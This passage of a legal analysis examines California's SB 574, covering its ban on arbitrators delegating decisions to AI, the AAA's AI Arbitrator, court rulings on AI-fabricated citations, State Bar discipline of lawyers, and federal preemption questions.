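Section 1282.1 prohibits this process if a human who approves a machine-drafted award has still delegated "any part" of the decision. ComplexDiscovery noted in August that the text leaves this open. The American Arbitration Association's terms of use, *Digital Dispute Resolution Center™* (2025), state that the platform uses generative AI to produce a draft award, so the AAA can't avoid the question by arguing that the platform falls outside the definition of generative AI.

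The strongest argument for the American Arbitration Association (AAA) is that a draft award does not decide the case. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes the AI's output as a recommended award and makes the human arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting its mistakes. Judges have long signed opinions that their law clerks drafted, and are still regarded as having decided the cases themselves. The August amendments also help the AAA, because they removed the ban on tasks that could influence a decision, as a draft award plainly could.

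On the other hand, the AAA's rules call the AI's work "a preliminary decision", which sounds like part of a decision-making process. The bill's ban on delegating "any part" of that process also suggests that final human approval is not enough. Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* concluded from the Senate's text that California cases could not use the AI Arbitrator if the bill became law. The bill still contains the ban, which is the best support for that conclusion.

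The AAA could also argue that its arbitrators delegate nothing, since the parties and the AAA assign the work to the AI before the human arbitrator joins the case. A court would probably reject that argument, because an arbitrator who adopts the AI's conclusion has still left part of the decision to it. Accepting the argument would also let any provider avoid the ban by setting up the software itself.

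The outcome should therefore depend on what the human arbitrator does. Suppose a contractor claims $80,000 for extra work, and the AI drafts an award of $52,000 after rejecting three invoices. If the arbitrator just reads the draft, finds it sensible and signs it, AI has decided which invoices count. But an arbitrator who compares the invoices with the contract, reaches a conclusion on each and finds that the draft agrees has made the decision personally, even if AI wrote every sentence of the award.

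That distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because people tend to accept a persuasive draft unless they have already formed their own view. An arbitrator could guard against this by reading the submissions and noting a conclusion on each issue before opening the AI's analysis. The AAA's process gives the arbitrator the AI's summaries and analysis before the award, so its California arbitrators would need the discipline to read the parties' submissions first. This would reduce the savings from using AI, since reading takes up much of an arbitrator's time.

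The closest court decision is *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, in which the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitral award on 22 April 2026. The award had dismissed a claim for about C$1.2 million as too late, and none of the legal sources the arbitrator cited existed. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

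The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, told a trade publication that he had written the award himself before asking a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. But the court found that he had "delegated part of his decision-making power" (quoted in Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, *When AI Hallucinates the Law*, 2026). Section 1282.1 uses similar wording. If a California court followed the decision, an arbitrator who relied on unverified AI citations for the central reasoning could breach the ban, even though the Legislature deleted the separate rule on unverifiable sources.

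The court also compared AI to a law clerk, who may help as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the reasoning. It would not annul an award merely because it contained a false reference or because AI had helped write it. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* concludes that the award could have survived if the arbitrator had verified the sources, or if the false ones had been minor. Under that reasoning, an AAA arbitrator who checks a draft carefully would have a good defense. But the decision does not bind California courts, and the Quebec court was not interpreting a statute with the words "any part."

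### The association's opposition

The Assembly committee's July analysis lists the AAA as "oppose unless amended", meaning that it might drop its opposition if legislators change the text. In its letter, the AAA agreed with several of the bill's aims and pointed to its own AI standards, but warned that safeguards could "inadvertently impede innovation" if legislators did not calibrate them carefully. The passages the committee quoted do not identify the amendment the AAA wanted or mention the AI Arbitrator.

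The AAA remained a listed opponent of the bill after the August cuts and does not appear to have withdrawn its opposition since.

The American Arbitration Association's stated principles are close to the statute's. According to Bloomberg Government, its guidance already calls for independent human judgment, checking AI output against trusted sources, and telling the parties which AI tools an arbitrator used. The main disagreement is probably over whether these should be flexible professional standards or statutory requirements that a losing party can use to challenge an award. An explicit exception for parties who agree to AI drafting would have addressed much of that concern, but the Legislature did not add one.

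### Setting aside an award

Section 1282.1 does not provide a penalty or explain what happens to an award if the arbitrator breaks the rule. A losing party would have to rely on Section 1286.2 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which lets a California court set aside an award on these grounds:

- A party obtained the award through corruption, fraud or other undue means.
- An arbitrator was corrupt.
- A neutral arbitrator's misconduct substantially prejudiced a party.
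- The arbitrators exceeded their powers, and the court can't correct the award without changing its substance.
- The arbitrators substantially prejudiced a party by refusing to postpone the hearing or hear important evidence, or by other conduct contrary to the state's arbitration statutes.
- An arbitrator failed to disclose a known ground for disqualification, or refused to step down when the law required it.

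An ordinary mistake of law or fact is not on the list. The ground for conduct contrary to the arbitration statutes fits best, because Section 1282.1 will be one of those statutes. But the party must also show substantial prejudice, which will be difficult if the award looks correct. In the $80,000 example, it would not be enough for the contractor to show that the arbitrator signed the AI's draft without reading it. The contractor's case would be much stronger if the AI had overlooked a signed change order that justified one of the rejected invoices.

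A party could instead argue that an arbitrator who delegates a decision exceeds their powers. This ground does not require separate proof of prejudice. The petitioner in *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a federal case in Southern California, relied on it. He alleged that an AAA arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide his dispute with the video game company Valve and had combined claims without consent. His petition, quoted in Mondaq's *From Algorithms to Awards*, compared outsourcing a decision to AI with outsourcing it to a person the parties had not appointed, something courts have set awards aside for.

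In December 2025, the court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on that argument or on whether the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide the case. The case raised no question of federal law and involved less than the $75,000 minimum for a dispute between citizens of different states. No later ruling on the merits seems to have been reported. State courts have no such minimum, so most challenges under Section 1282.1 will probably go there.

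Proof may be an even bigger obstacle. Parties in AAA cases don't see the AI's draft, and under the AAA's rules they agree not to call the arbitrator or its staff as witnesses. They can request case documents, but the AAA may withhold any it considers privileged or confidential. A losing party may therefore be unable to learn whether the human arbitrator changed the draft at all. The Quebec applicants had an easier task because the invented citations appeared in the award, and the court did not require expert evidence that AI had produced them. But David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, told Bloomberg Government that he doubted a hallucinated citation alone would justify overturning an award under U.S. federal law.

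The winner will also argue that someone who chose an AI-led process cannot complain about it after losing. California's Civil Code lets people waive a law's protection if it exists solely for their benefit, but does not let them contract out of a law "established for a public reason". The loser would have to argue that Section 1282.1 was established for a public reason, and Umberg's statements about protecting people who receive legal services do not settle whether it was. A court is likely to have little sympathy for a company that opted in with a lawyer's advice, and more for someone who did not understand what "preliminary decision" meant.

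A complaint to the State Bar may sometimes be an alternative, though it can't change an award. SB 574 amends a voluntary program under which the State Bar will certify arbitrators, mediators and the firms that provide them. The State Bar, or an organization it approves, will now receive and investigate complaints, which the earlier law left to providers' own procedures. The process is confidential, but the State Bar may name anyone it finds in violation and can revoke a certification. Daily Journal's *Mediators win narrower disclosure rules, indigent defense bill advances* (2026) reported that in August, after weeks of lobbying by mediators, legislators narrowed what mediators must disclose to the State Bar. The final text applies the disclosure duty to a mediation only if a party had no lawyer. Certified providers must require arbitrators to follow the Judicial Council's ethics standards,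 which are separate from Section 1282.1, so a complaint about AI would have to show a breach of those standards.

### The Federal Arbitration Act

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes arbitration agreements in contracts involving interstate commerce enforceable, except on grounds that would defeat any contract. It overrides conflicting state laws. The Senate Judiciary Committee concluded in January that SB 574 should not "run afoul" of the act, because the bill only provided guidelines on AI and was "not affecting the arbitration of claims". The Senate's floor analysis repeated the conclusion word for word before the vote.

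The reasoning works for an ordinary arbitration, where the contract says nothing about AI. In that case, Section 1282.1 leaves the agreement to arbitrate fully enforceable and regulates only the arbitrator's conduct. States already regulate that conduct when they require arbitrators to disclose conflicts of interest. In *Volt v. Stanford* (1989), the US Supreme Court let California apply one of its own arbitration procedures to parties whose contract had chosen California law.

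The ban is harder to justify if the parties have agreed to an AI decision. The Senate committee noted that both parties must opt in to the AI Arbitrator, but it did not consider how the ban would affect parties who do. Suppose two companies agree in writing that AI will make a preliminary decision and that a human will change it only if it contains a clear error. An arbitrator who followed that agreement would violate Section 1282.1. The state would then be going beyond a guideline and preventing the parties from arbitrating on their chosen terms.

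Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that the federal act basically requires courts to enforce agreements and awards according to their terms. Horton pointed to Supreme Court precedent against state rules that interfere with "fundamental attributes of arbitration", and thought a categorical ban on AI would be at risk. SB 574 still lets arbitrators use AI for research and clerical work, so it is not a categorical ban, though it would come closer to one if courts interpreted "any part" broadly.

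California's best reply is that a decision by the chosen human is a fundamental attribute of arbitration. The Quebec court reasoned similarly that parties who select an arbitrator may expect that person to decide. But this argument rests on the parties' choice, so it is much weaker when they have chosen AI. The state would then have to argue that arbitration requires human judgment whatever the parties want. France allows only a natural person to act as an arbitrator, but Section 1282.1 contains no such rule.

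The ban applies to "an arbitrator" who delegates, but an agreement to have AI alone decide a dispute involves no human arbitrator who could delegate. Schmitz doubts that the federal act would protect such a decision. If the process is not arbitration under the act, the act would not stop California from refusing to enforce the decision. The parties might still be able to treat the result as an ordinary contract, as when people agree to accept an appraiser's valuation.

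The Senate committee was therefore too confident. Section 1282.1 will probably survive where nobody agreed to use AI, but its application to parties who agreed to an AI-led process is open to serious challenge. A court could avoid much of the conflict by holding that an arbitrator who independently reviews an AI draft has not delegated any part of the decision.

### Rules for judges

SB 574 does not prohibit judges from delegating decisions to AI. The Judicial Council's Rule 10.430 covers court staff, and judges when they do work other than deciding cases, such as managing a budget. A court that allows generative AI for this work must have a policy that protects nonpublic information and prohibits unlawful discrimination. The policy must also require reasonable steps to check accuracy and remove biased content, and disclosure when a public work consists entirely of AI output.

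Standard 10.80 covers judges' work on cases, where mistakes matter most, but it is only advisory. The table compares it with the binding rule for arbitrators.

| | Arbitrators: Section 1282.1 | Judges deciding cases: Standard 10.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating decisions to AI | Forbidden | No provision |
| AI information from outside the record | Only after telling the parties and, as far as practical, hearing them | No provision |
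| Accuracy | No specific rule, but the duty of competence remains | Should take reasonable steps to verify material and correct errors |
| Nonpublic information | No provision | Should keep it out of public AI systems |
| Bias | No specific rule, but the duty of neutrality remains | Should not use AI to discriminate unlawfully, and should take reasonable steps to remove biased content |
| Disclosure | To the parties, for information from outside the record | Should consider it for content provided to the public |

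Where the standard is silent, judges are still bound by the California Code of Judicial Ethics. It prohibits them from independently investigating the facts of a case, including online, so a judge who asked a chatbot how long concrete takes to cure could violate it. The gap on confidentiality matters more for arbitrators. An arbitrator who pastes a party's trade secrets into a free chatbot may breach a contract or an ethics rule, but probably doesn't violate SB 574. Section 6068.1 covers attorneys practicing law, which generally doesn't include deciding a dispute as a neutral.

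There is a reasonable case for stricter rules on delegation by arbitrators than by judges, because an arbitrator's errors usually stand, while a party can appeal a judge's legal errors and have a higher court examine the reasoning. The difference is smaller in practice, because many people can't afford an appeal and trial judges decide many motions with little explanation.

Courts are already testing AI for this work. According to the Assembly committee, the Los Angeles County Superior Court is piloting an AI clerk for judges, made by the company Learned Hand, that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. At least nine other states had active pilots. The committee did not report how accurate the Los Angeles tool was or how many rulings it had affected. The committee cited a May 2026 CalMatters article with the words "you won't know if it's looking at your case" in its headline.

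The June version of SB 574 would have required judicial officers to disclose whether they, or anyone else involved in researching or drafting a ruling, such as a law clerk, had relied on generative AI. The requirement covered every order, finding and recommendation. Daily Journal's *AI ethics bill for courts moves ahead in Assembly committee* reported that the Judicial Council had adopted "similar rules" the year before, but the council's Standard 10.80 only asks judges to consider disclosure.

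The July amendments replaced the clause with what is now Section 180 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which requires the Judicial Council to "publicly revisit, and revise as necessary" Standard 10.80 as generative AI develops. The section sets no deadline and does not require the council to consider disclosure. The council could comply by holding a public review and deciding that the standard needs no changes.

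The published analyses do not explain why the Legislature dropped the clause. Judges traditionally keep their discussions with law clerks private, and a duty to report what a clerk used would have intruded on that privacy. The notice could also have become as routine as the one from lawyers. Both objections have some weight, but a narrower clause could have required disclosure only when AI drafted a ruling or recommended its outcome. The losing party has a much stronger interest in knowing that than in knowing whether a clerk used an AI search tool.

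A person who suspects that AI decided their case will have little success suing the judge. T. Matthew Phillips, a California-licensed lawyer representing himself, sued the Nevada state judge Mari Parlade over rulings in a family law case, alleging that Parlade had relied wholly on AI. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, the federal court in Nevada dismissed his complaint with prejudice on 12 August 2026, so he can't file it again.

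The court applied absolute judicial immunity, which protects judges from lawsuits over their judicial acts. Berman (2026) explains in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made* that the immunity has two exceptions, when the judge clearly had no jurisdiction at all and when the act was not judicial. Courts decide whether an act is judicial by considering whether it is a normal judicial function, whether it took place in chambers, whether the dispute centered on a pending case, and whether it arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, so the court did not need to determine whether Parlade had used AI. Berman saw no facts in the court's summary of the complaint to support the allegation of AI use.

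The ruling does not make it lawful for a judge to hand a case to AI. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh observed that the remedies would be an appeal or judicial discipline if such an allegation were true. An appeal can correct a ruling that is wrong on the law or the evidence even if nobody proves that AI wrote it. Discipline depends much more on disclosure, because people can't complain about a judge's use of AI unless they know about it.

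## Who sets and enforces the rules for lawyers

Lawyers lack the immunity that protects judges, so a client can sue a lawyer who misuses AI. The State Bar can also try to have the lawyer suspended or disbarred. The new Section 6068.1 sets no penalty of its own, according to the enacted text on GovBuddy. But under Section 6103 of the Business and Professions Code, a lawyer can be suspended or disbarred for violating an attorney's duties, and a breach of Section 6068.1 should count as such a violation.

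### From complaint to discipline

A discipline case usually goes through these stages:

1. Someone complains about the lawyer, or a court or the lawyer reports a sanction.
2. The State Bar's prosecutors, the Office of Chief Trial Counsel, investigate and decide whether to file charges.
3. The lawyer has 20 days to answer. The two sides may then agree on the facts and a penalty in a document called a stipulation.
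4. If they do not agree, a State Bar Court judge holds a trial, where the prosecutors must prove the charges by clear and convincing evidence.
5. The State Bar Court can issue a reproval, a formal reprimand, but suspension and disbarment require an order of the California Supreme Court.

Ignoring the charges puts a lawyer at particular risk of disbarment. State Bar Court of California's *Hearing Department* (2026) lists five disbarment decisions from July, four of them against lawyers who defaulted.

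When a court sanctions an attorney, state law requires the court to notify the State Bar and the attorney to report the sanction within 30 days. Neither has to report monetary sanctions of less than $1,000 or sanctions for failing to provide discovery. A Los Angeles judge ordered a lawyer for the insurer State Farm to pay $999.99 for motions that contained invented quotations and citations to nonexistent cases, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. In April 2026 a federal magistrate judge fined the Fresno lawyer Lenden Webb $1,001. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) reported that Webb's main fault was failing to supervise a colleague who had filed AI-fabricated citations.

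Both amounts look deliberate. A judge can effectively decide whether a lawyer has to report a fine by raising or lowering it by a dollar or two. The exemption for small sums applies only to monetary sanctions, so a lawyer must report an order to take a course on AI even if the course costs less than $999.99.

Many breaches of Section 6068.1 will never lead to a court sanction. If a lawyer puts a client's secrets into a free chatbot, the client and the judge will usually not find out. Rule 8.3 of the Rules of Professional Conduct requires lawyers to report certain dishonest conduct by other lawyers, including reckless misrepresentation, but not ordinary carelessness with AI. Enforcement of the confidentiality and delegation rules will therefore depend heavily on former employees and on clients who discover a breach by accident.

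An opposing lawyer who discovers a breach may complain to the State Bar, but Rule 3.10 forbids threatening disciplinary charges to gain an advantage in a civil dispute.

### Cases under the older rules

The State Bar was disciplining lawyers over false citations before SB 574 passed. In February 2026, the State Bar Court approved a stipulation with a Los Angeles lawyer whose appellate briefs contained many invented quotations. The court found that he had "recklessly and with gross negligence" failed to perform competently (Konnath 2026, *Calif. Atty Agrees To Discipline From State Bar Over AI Errors*).

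Sepideh Ardestani's case, described in Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse*, gives a better idea of the likely penalty. Ardestani filed one motion in a proposed class action over wages. The motion cited decisions that did not exist, did not contain the quoted words or did not support the argument. The federal court imposed a $1,500 sanction. In April 2026 the State Bar Court then approved a one-year suspension, of which Ardestani serves only the first 30 days if they comply with the terms of probation. Ardestani also had to pay $1,000 and take courses.

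The State Bar Court counted a lack of candor against Ardestani, who had called the errors "minor" and "typographical". The mitigating factors were 14 years without discipline, good character and the strain of caring for an ill father.

Ardestani denied that AI had caused the errors, and the State Bar did not need to prove otherwise. But most of the duties in Section 6068.1 apply only to an attorney who uses generative AI, so if a lawyer denies using it, prosecutors may find it easier to bring a case over false citations under the older rules.

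Lawyers who are dishonest about their mistakes have faced longer suspensions:

- The Ninth Circuit suspended Mike Singh Sethi for six months in June 2026 over a brief with hallucinations and false statements about his use of AI. In Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026), the immigration board imposed a matching suspension, although Sethi had argued that disclosure or verification requirements could deal with the risk.
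- Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson in November 2026 for dishonesty about four hallucinated cases and for other violations, as Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reported.

In other cases, AI misuse is only part of the misconduct. The Los Angeles eviction lawyer Dennis Block received a stayed suspension and probation in July. *LA eviction lawyer Dennis Block faces probation over AI misuse, client charges* (Rynning, 2026) reported that Block had also admitted charging improper fees, so it is unclear what penalty he would have received for AI misuse alone.

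### What the new section would have changed

The charges against Steven Romeyn, an attorney in a personal injury case, show how SB 574 would work in practice. The State Bar of California's *Notice of Disciplinary Charges* (2026) accuses him of filing an opposition brief in October 2025 that was "replete" with fabricated authority. His firm told the court that he had used an AI drafting tool without permission. Romeyn acknowledged in a declaration that AI had helped produce the first draft, but said he had not known this when he filed the brief. The charges are allegations, and the State Bar Court's July list contains no decision on them.

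Romeyn also told the court that he had verified several citations but not all of them, and that no statewide Judicial Council rule required litigants to disclose AI use. From January 2027, saying he had not verified every citation would amount to admitting a breach of the citation rule in Section 128.7, unless another responsible attorney had checked the rest. The lack of a Judicial Council rule would no longer help him, because Section 6068.1 will require disclosure.

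His claim that he didn't know about the AI would still matter, since a lawyer can't easily disclose something they don't know. But the State Bar was able to charge him without relying on an AI rule. It used Rule 1.3, which requires diligence, and Section 6106, which covers acts of moral turpitude, including serious dishonesty. The notice alleges that he either knew the authorities were fabricated or was grossly negligent in not knowing.

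The new section also appears to require less fault. Rules 1.1 and 1.3 forbid a lawyer to fail in competence or diligence intentionally, recklessly, repeatedly or through gross negligence, but Section 6068.1 doesn't include those words. A careful lawyer who once pasted a client's unpublished sales figures into the wrong chat window would probably not violate Rule 1.1, but would fail the access test. The State Bar Court has traditionally been reluctant to discipline lawyers for simple negligence, so it may require more than that before imposing a penalty. Until it decides, prosecutors have more latitude to bring charges than they had before.

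### The lawyer who sought an alternative program

In July 2026 a State Bar Court judge explained why she had declined to refer a lawyer to the court's Alternative Discipline Program. The lawyer was accused of filing nonexistent citations drafted by AI. According to Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program*, the lawyer had offered no grounds for a referral, and the judge was unsure that any could exist.

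The program is for lawyers whose substance use or mental health problems contributed to their misconduct. Those who complete it can receive a lighter penalty. Two lawyers on the July list received public reprovals through the program. The judge was probably doubtful because trusting a chatbot too much is not a condition that treatment can address. A lawyer who filed fake citations during a severe depression would have a more plausible request.

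The refusal meant the case would continue as an ordinary prosecution. It was not a finding of guilt. No final outcome appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

### Malpractice suits

A client who sues for malpractice must prove that the lawyer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss. SB 574 does not create a separate right to sue, but it could help the client prove the breach. Under Section 669 of the Evidence Code, a court presumes that someone was negligent if they violated a statute, the violation caused the injury, and the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury to that kind of person. The lawyer can rebut the presumption by showing that they did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

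The presumption fits some duties better than others. The access test plainly protects clients, so a client whose trade secret leaked through a chatbot could rely on it. The duty to tell the court about AI mainly serves the court, and a client would struggle to show that a missing notice caused them any loss.

Causation is usually harder to prove. A client who blames a lost case on false citations must show that a competent brief would have produced a better result. In *Noland*, the Court of Appeal found the client's arguments meritless, so better citations would probably not have won her appeal. She would have had a stronger claim for the fees she paid for the briefs. The clients in *Guerra Quezada*, who forfeited claims partly because of their lawyer's poor citations, would still have to prove that those claims could have succeeded.

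People other than clients are even less likely to recover money. Section 6068.1 protects a witness whose medical records a lawyer entered into a chatbot, but lawyers generally owe no duty of care to witnesses. The witness can complain to the State Bar.

A Daily Journal commentary on malpractice risk advises lawyers to treat AI "like a junior law clerk" and check each citation. This is sound advice for avoiding both discipline and lawsuits, although the statute is stricter about AI than about clerks. A lawyer may need a vendor contract before giving a client's file to an AI system, but not before giving it to a clerk.

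### The Legislature's power over lawyers

The California Supreme Court has inherent power to admit lawyers to practice and to discipline them, meaning that the power belongs to the court as part of the judicial branch and does not depend on a statute. The Legislature may also regulate lawyers, but it may not defeat or materially impair the court's exercise of its functions.

A California statute let the board that decides workers' compensation claims suspend lawyers from appearing before it. In *Hustedt v. Workers' Comp. Appeals Bd.* (1981), the California Supreme Court struck down the statute as it applied to lawyers, because the constitution puts the courts in charge of lawyers and the statute gave disciplinary power to a body outside them.

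*In re Attorney Discipline System* (1998) arose after the governor vetoed a bill that would have authorized most of the State Bar's annual fees, and the discipline system nearly stopped working. The California Supreme Court imposed a fee on lawyers to restore it, and held that its inherent power allowed it to do so without the Legislature. It also confirmed that the Legislature could go on regulating the profession as long as it did not materially impair the court's power.

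SB 574 should pass this test. It gives no outside agency the power to discipline lawyers, and the Supreme Court still makes the final decision on suspension and disbarment. The court can also interpret the new duties or adopt stricter ones. The Legislature has set attorneys' basic duties in Section 6068 for decades, and a duty to verify AI output is similar to the duty not to mislead a judge. In *Obrien v. Jones* (2000), the court upheld a law letting the governor and legislative leaders appoint some State Bar Court judges, which affected the discipline system far more directly than SB 574 does.

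A challenge would be more serious if the court wanted to permit something that SB 574 forbids. For example, the court could adopt a rule letting lawyers send clients simple AI-written contracts without individual review, provided that the State Bar had tested the system. That rule would conflict with SB 574's ban on delegating the practice of law. The court might conclude that the ban impaired its power to decide how lawyers may practice. Or it might treat the statute as a minimum standard that its own rules can exceed but not lower. No such rule exists, so the conflict is hypothetical for now.

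The duties concerning court documents raise little additional difficulty, because the Legislature has long regulated procedure in the state's courts and the constitution requires the Judicial Council's rules to be consistent with statutes.

### The court's own work on AI

The Supreme Court had started its own process before Umberg added AI to SB 574. On 22 August 2025 its executive officer, Jorge Navarrete, wrote on the court's behalf to direct the State Bar to consider moving the principles of its 2023 AI guidance into the comments to the Rules of Professional Conduct. He also asked the State Bar to give attention to AI agents.

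In reply, COPRAC drafted comments to six rules. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026), in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, explain that the committee approved them for public comment on 13 March 2026 and accepted responses until 4 May. The rules concerned are:

- Rule 1.1, on competence;
- Rule 1.4, on communication with clients;
- Rule 1.6, on confidentiality;
- Rule 3.3, on honesty toward courts;
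- Rule 5.1, on supervising other lawyers;
- Rule 5.3, on supervising staff who are not lawyers.

The proposals would leave the text of the rules unchanged. That limits their force, because under Rule 1.0 a comment explains a rule but is not itself a basis for discipline. As of mid-May, COPRAC still had to consider the responses and take the proposals to the State Bar's board, and the Supreme Court would then have to approve them. No approval appears to have been announced by early December 2026.

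The board approved updated guidance on AI on 14 May 2026, replacing the 2023 version. The guidance explains how existing duties apply to AI but does not create new ones, so a lawyer who departs from it commits misconduct only if they also breach a rule or statute.

The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary association of lawyers, had addressed many of the same issues in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. The opinion advises lawyers to understand the tools they use, to match the amount of checking to the tool and the task, and to charge reasonable fees for AI-assisted work. It also calls for lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from user input, and states that a standard clause in an engagement letter is not enough. ABA opinions do not bind California lawyers, though California courts may consult them.

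The table compares the older rules and the State Bar of California's guidance with Section 6068.1.

| Subject | Older rules and 2026 guidance | Section 6068.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | A lawyer may not delegate professional judgment to AI | A lawyer may not delegate the practice of law to AI |
| Risky AI systems | A client may give informed consent to the risk | No exception for consent |
| Checking AI output | Review all output before submitting it to a court | Reasonable steps, including for every case and statutory citation |
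| Telling the court | Follow any disclosure rule that applies | Disclose AI use for all documents submitted |
| Telling the client | Consider explaining how the lawyer will use AI, and its risks and benefits | No rule |
| Supervision | Set firm policies and train lawyers and staff | No rule |
| Biased output | Take appropriate steps to comply with existing law | No rule |
| Fees | Absorb the cost of general AI subscriptions, and do not bill clients for time that AI saved | No rule |

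The statute is strictest on consent and on telling the court, while the guidance covers more of a lawyer's relationship with the client. Its advice on fees may matter more to many clients than anything in SB 574. If AI cuts a five-hour task to two hours, a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for only two. A firm may pass on the cost of an AI tool built for one client's case only if the fee agreement clearly provides for it, and may not add a markup without the client's informed written consent.

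### Is the law duplicative?

The discipline cases support Wayne Stacy's view that SB 574 is largely "duplicative" of existing ethics rules, at least on citations. Prosecutors used general rules on competence, diligence and honesty against Ardestani and Romeyn, and nothing in those cases suggests that the prosecutors lacked a legal basis for acting.

COPRAC's position in May also supports Stacy. The committee told the board that the guidance and the new comments would be enough until AI raised problems that existing rules did not adequately address, though more regulation might become necessary as the technology developed. The State Bar did not ask for SB 574 either. Its executive director, Laura Enderton-Speed, told an Assembly committee in June that the State Bar had no official position on the bill, the Daily Journal reported.

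Supporters of a statute reply that it is uniform and enforceable. That is a good reason to prefer a statute to guidance, because the State Bar can't discipline a lawyer merely for ignoring guidance. The reply is less effective against Stacy, who compared the bill with ethics rules, because the Rules of Professional Conduct already apply throughout the state and the State Bar enforces them.

The better reply is that parts of the law are new: the duty to tell courts about AI use, the personal verification rule, and the access test's protection of witnesses even when the client agrees. Stacy's description fits the duties to verify and correct output much better than it fits these parts.

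A rule that duplicates another can still be useful if it is easier to understand. "Verify every citation" is more specific than "act with reasonable diligence," and violations of it are harder to explain away. But a statute is slow to correct. The State Bar can revise its guidance at a board meeting, while fixing an unclear word in Section 6068.1 takes another bill. Lawyers must also now compare overlapping texts that differ on whether a client's consent matters.

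### Was California first?

Bloomberg Law called SB 574 "first-in-the-nation" legislation. According to Carolino, Holland & Knight more cautiously described California as one of the first states to explicitly regulate lawyers' use of generative AI.

The broader claim is true only of statutes that impose general duties on lawyers who use AI. Louisiana passed a narrower law in 2025, Act 250, which requires attorneys to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it in court. The state passed it in response to AI-made fakes, but it does not regulate how lawyers research, draft or protect client information. There appear to be no reports of an earlier state statute that combines duties like those in SB 574.

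Illinois adopted a statewide policy on AI in legal work before California did. The Illinois Supreme Court's policy, which took effect in January 2025, allows lawyers and judges to use AI, holds them responsible for the result and does not require lawyers to disclose that use in their filings. Connecticut's verification rule, unlike California's, also covers people without lawyers.

The difference partly reflects who regulates lawyers. In many states the highest court has exclusive or nearly exclusive power over the profession and might strike down a law like SB 574. California's more permissive test makes it easier for the Legislature to act. Courts elsewhere may adopt similar duties without a statute, so being first among legislatures is weaker evidence of leadership than it sounds.

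### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) described a "growing tension at the heart of U.S. AI governance" as Newsom considered the year's AI bills. Congress can override, or preempt, state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99-1 to remove it in July. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to preempt many of them.

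An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The task force would have to persuade a court that SB 574 conflicts with the Constitution or with an existing federal law. No such challenge appears to have been reported, and Congress does not appear to have enacted a general override by early December 2026.

If Congress passes a law preempting state AI rules, how much of SB 574 survives will depend on that law's wording. The citation rule in Section 128.7 would be the least likely to be preempted, because it is not specific to AI. The House's 2025 proposal exempted many generally applicable laws, and a similar exemption would probably protect that rule. Section 6068.1 is more vulnerable because it specifically regulates the use of AI. A broad federal ban on state rules about handling data in AI systems might cover the access test. California could argue that the test regulates lawyers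 and doesn't restrict how developers design AI products.

Courts would also hesitate to read a general federal AI law as taking over the regulation of lawyers, which states have traditionally controlled. In *American Bar Association v. FTC* (2005), a federal appeals court rejected the Federal Trade Commission's attempt to apply a financial privacy law to practicing lawyers because Congress had not clearly authorized it. California could make the same argument to defend Section 6068.1. The argument would fail if Congress expressly included lawyers, and it would not protect the section on arbitrators in a dispute under the Federal Arbitration Act.
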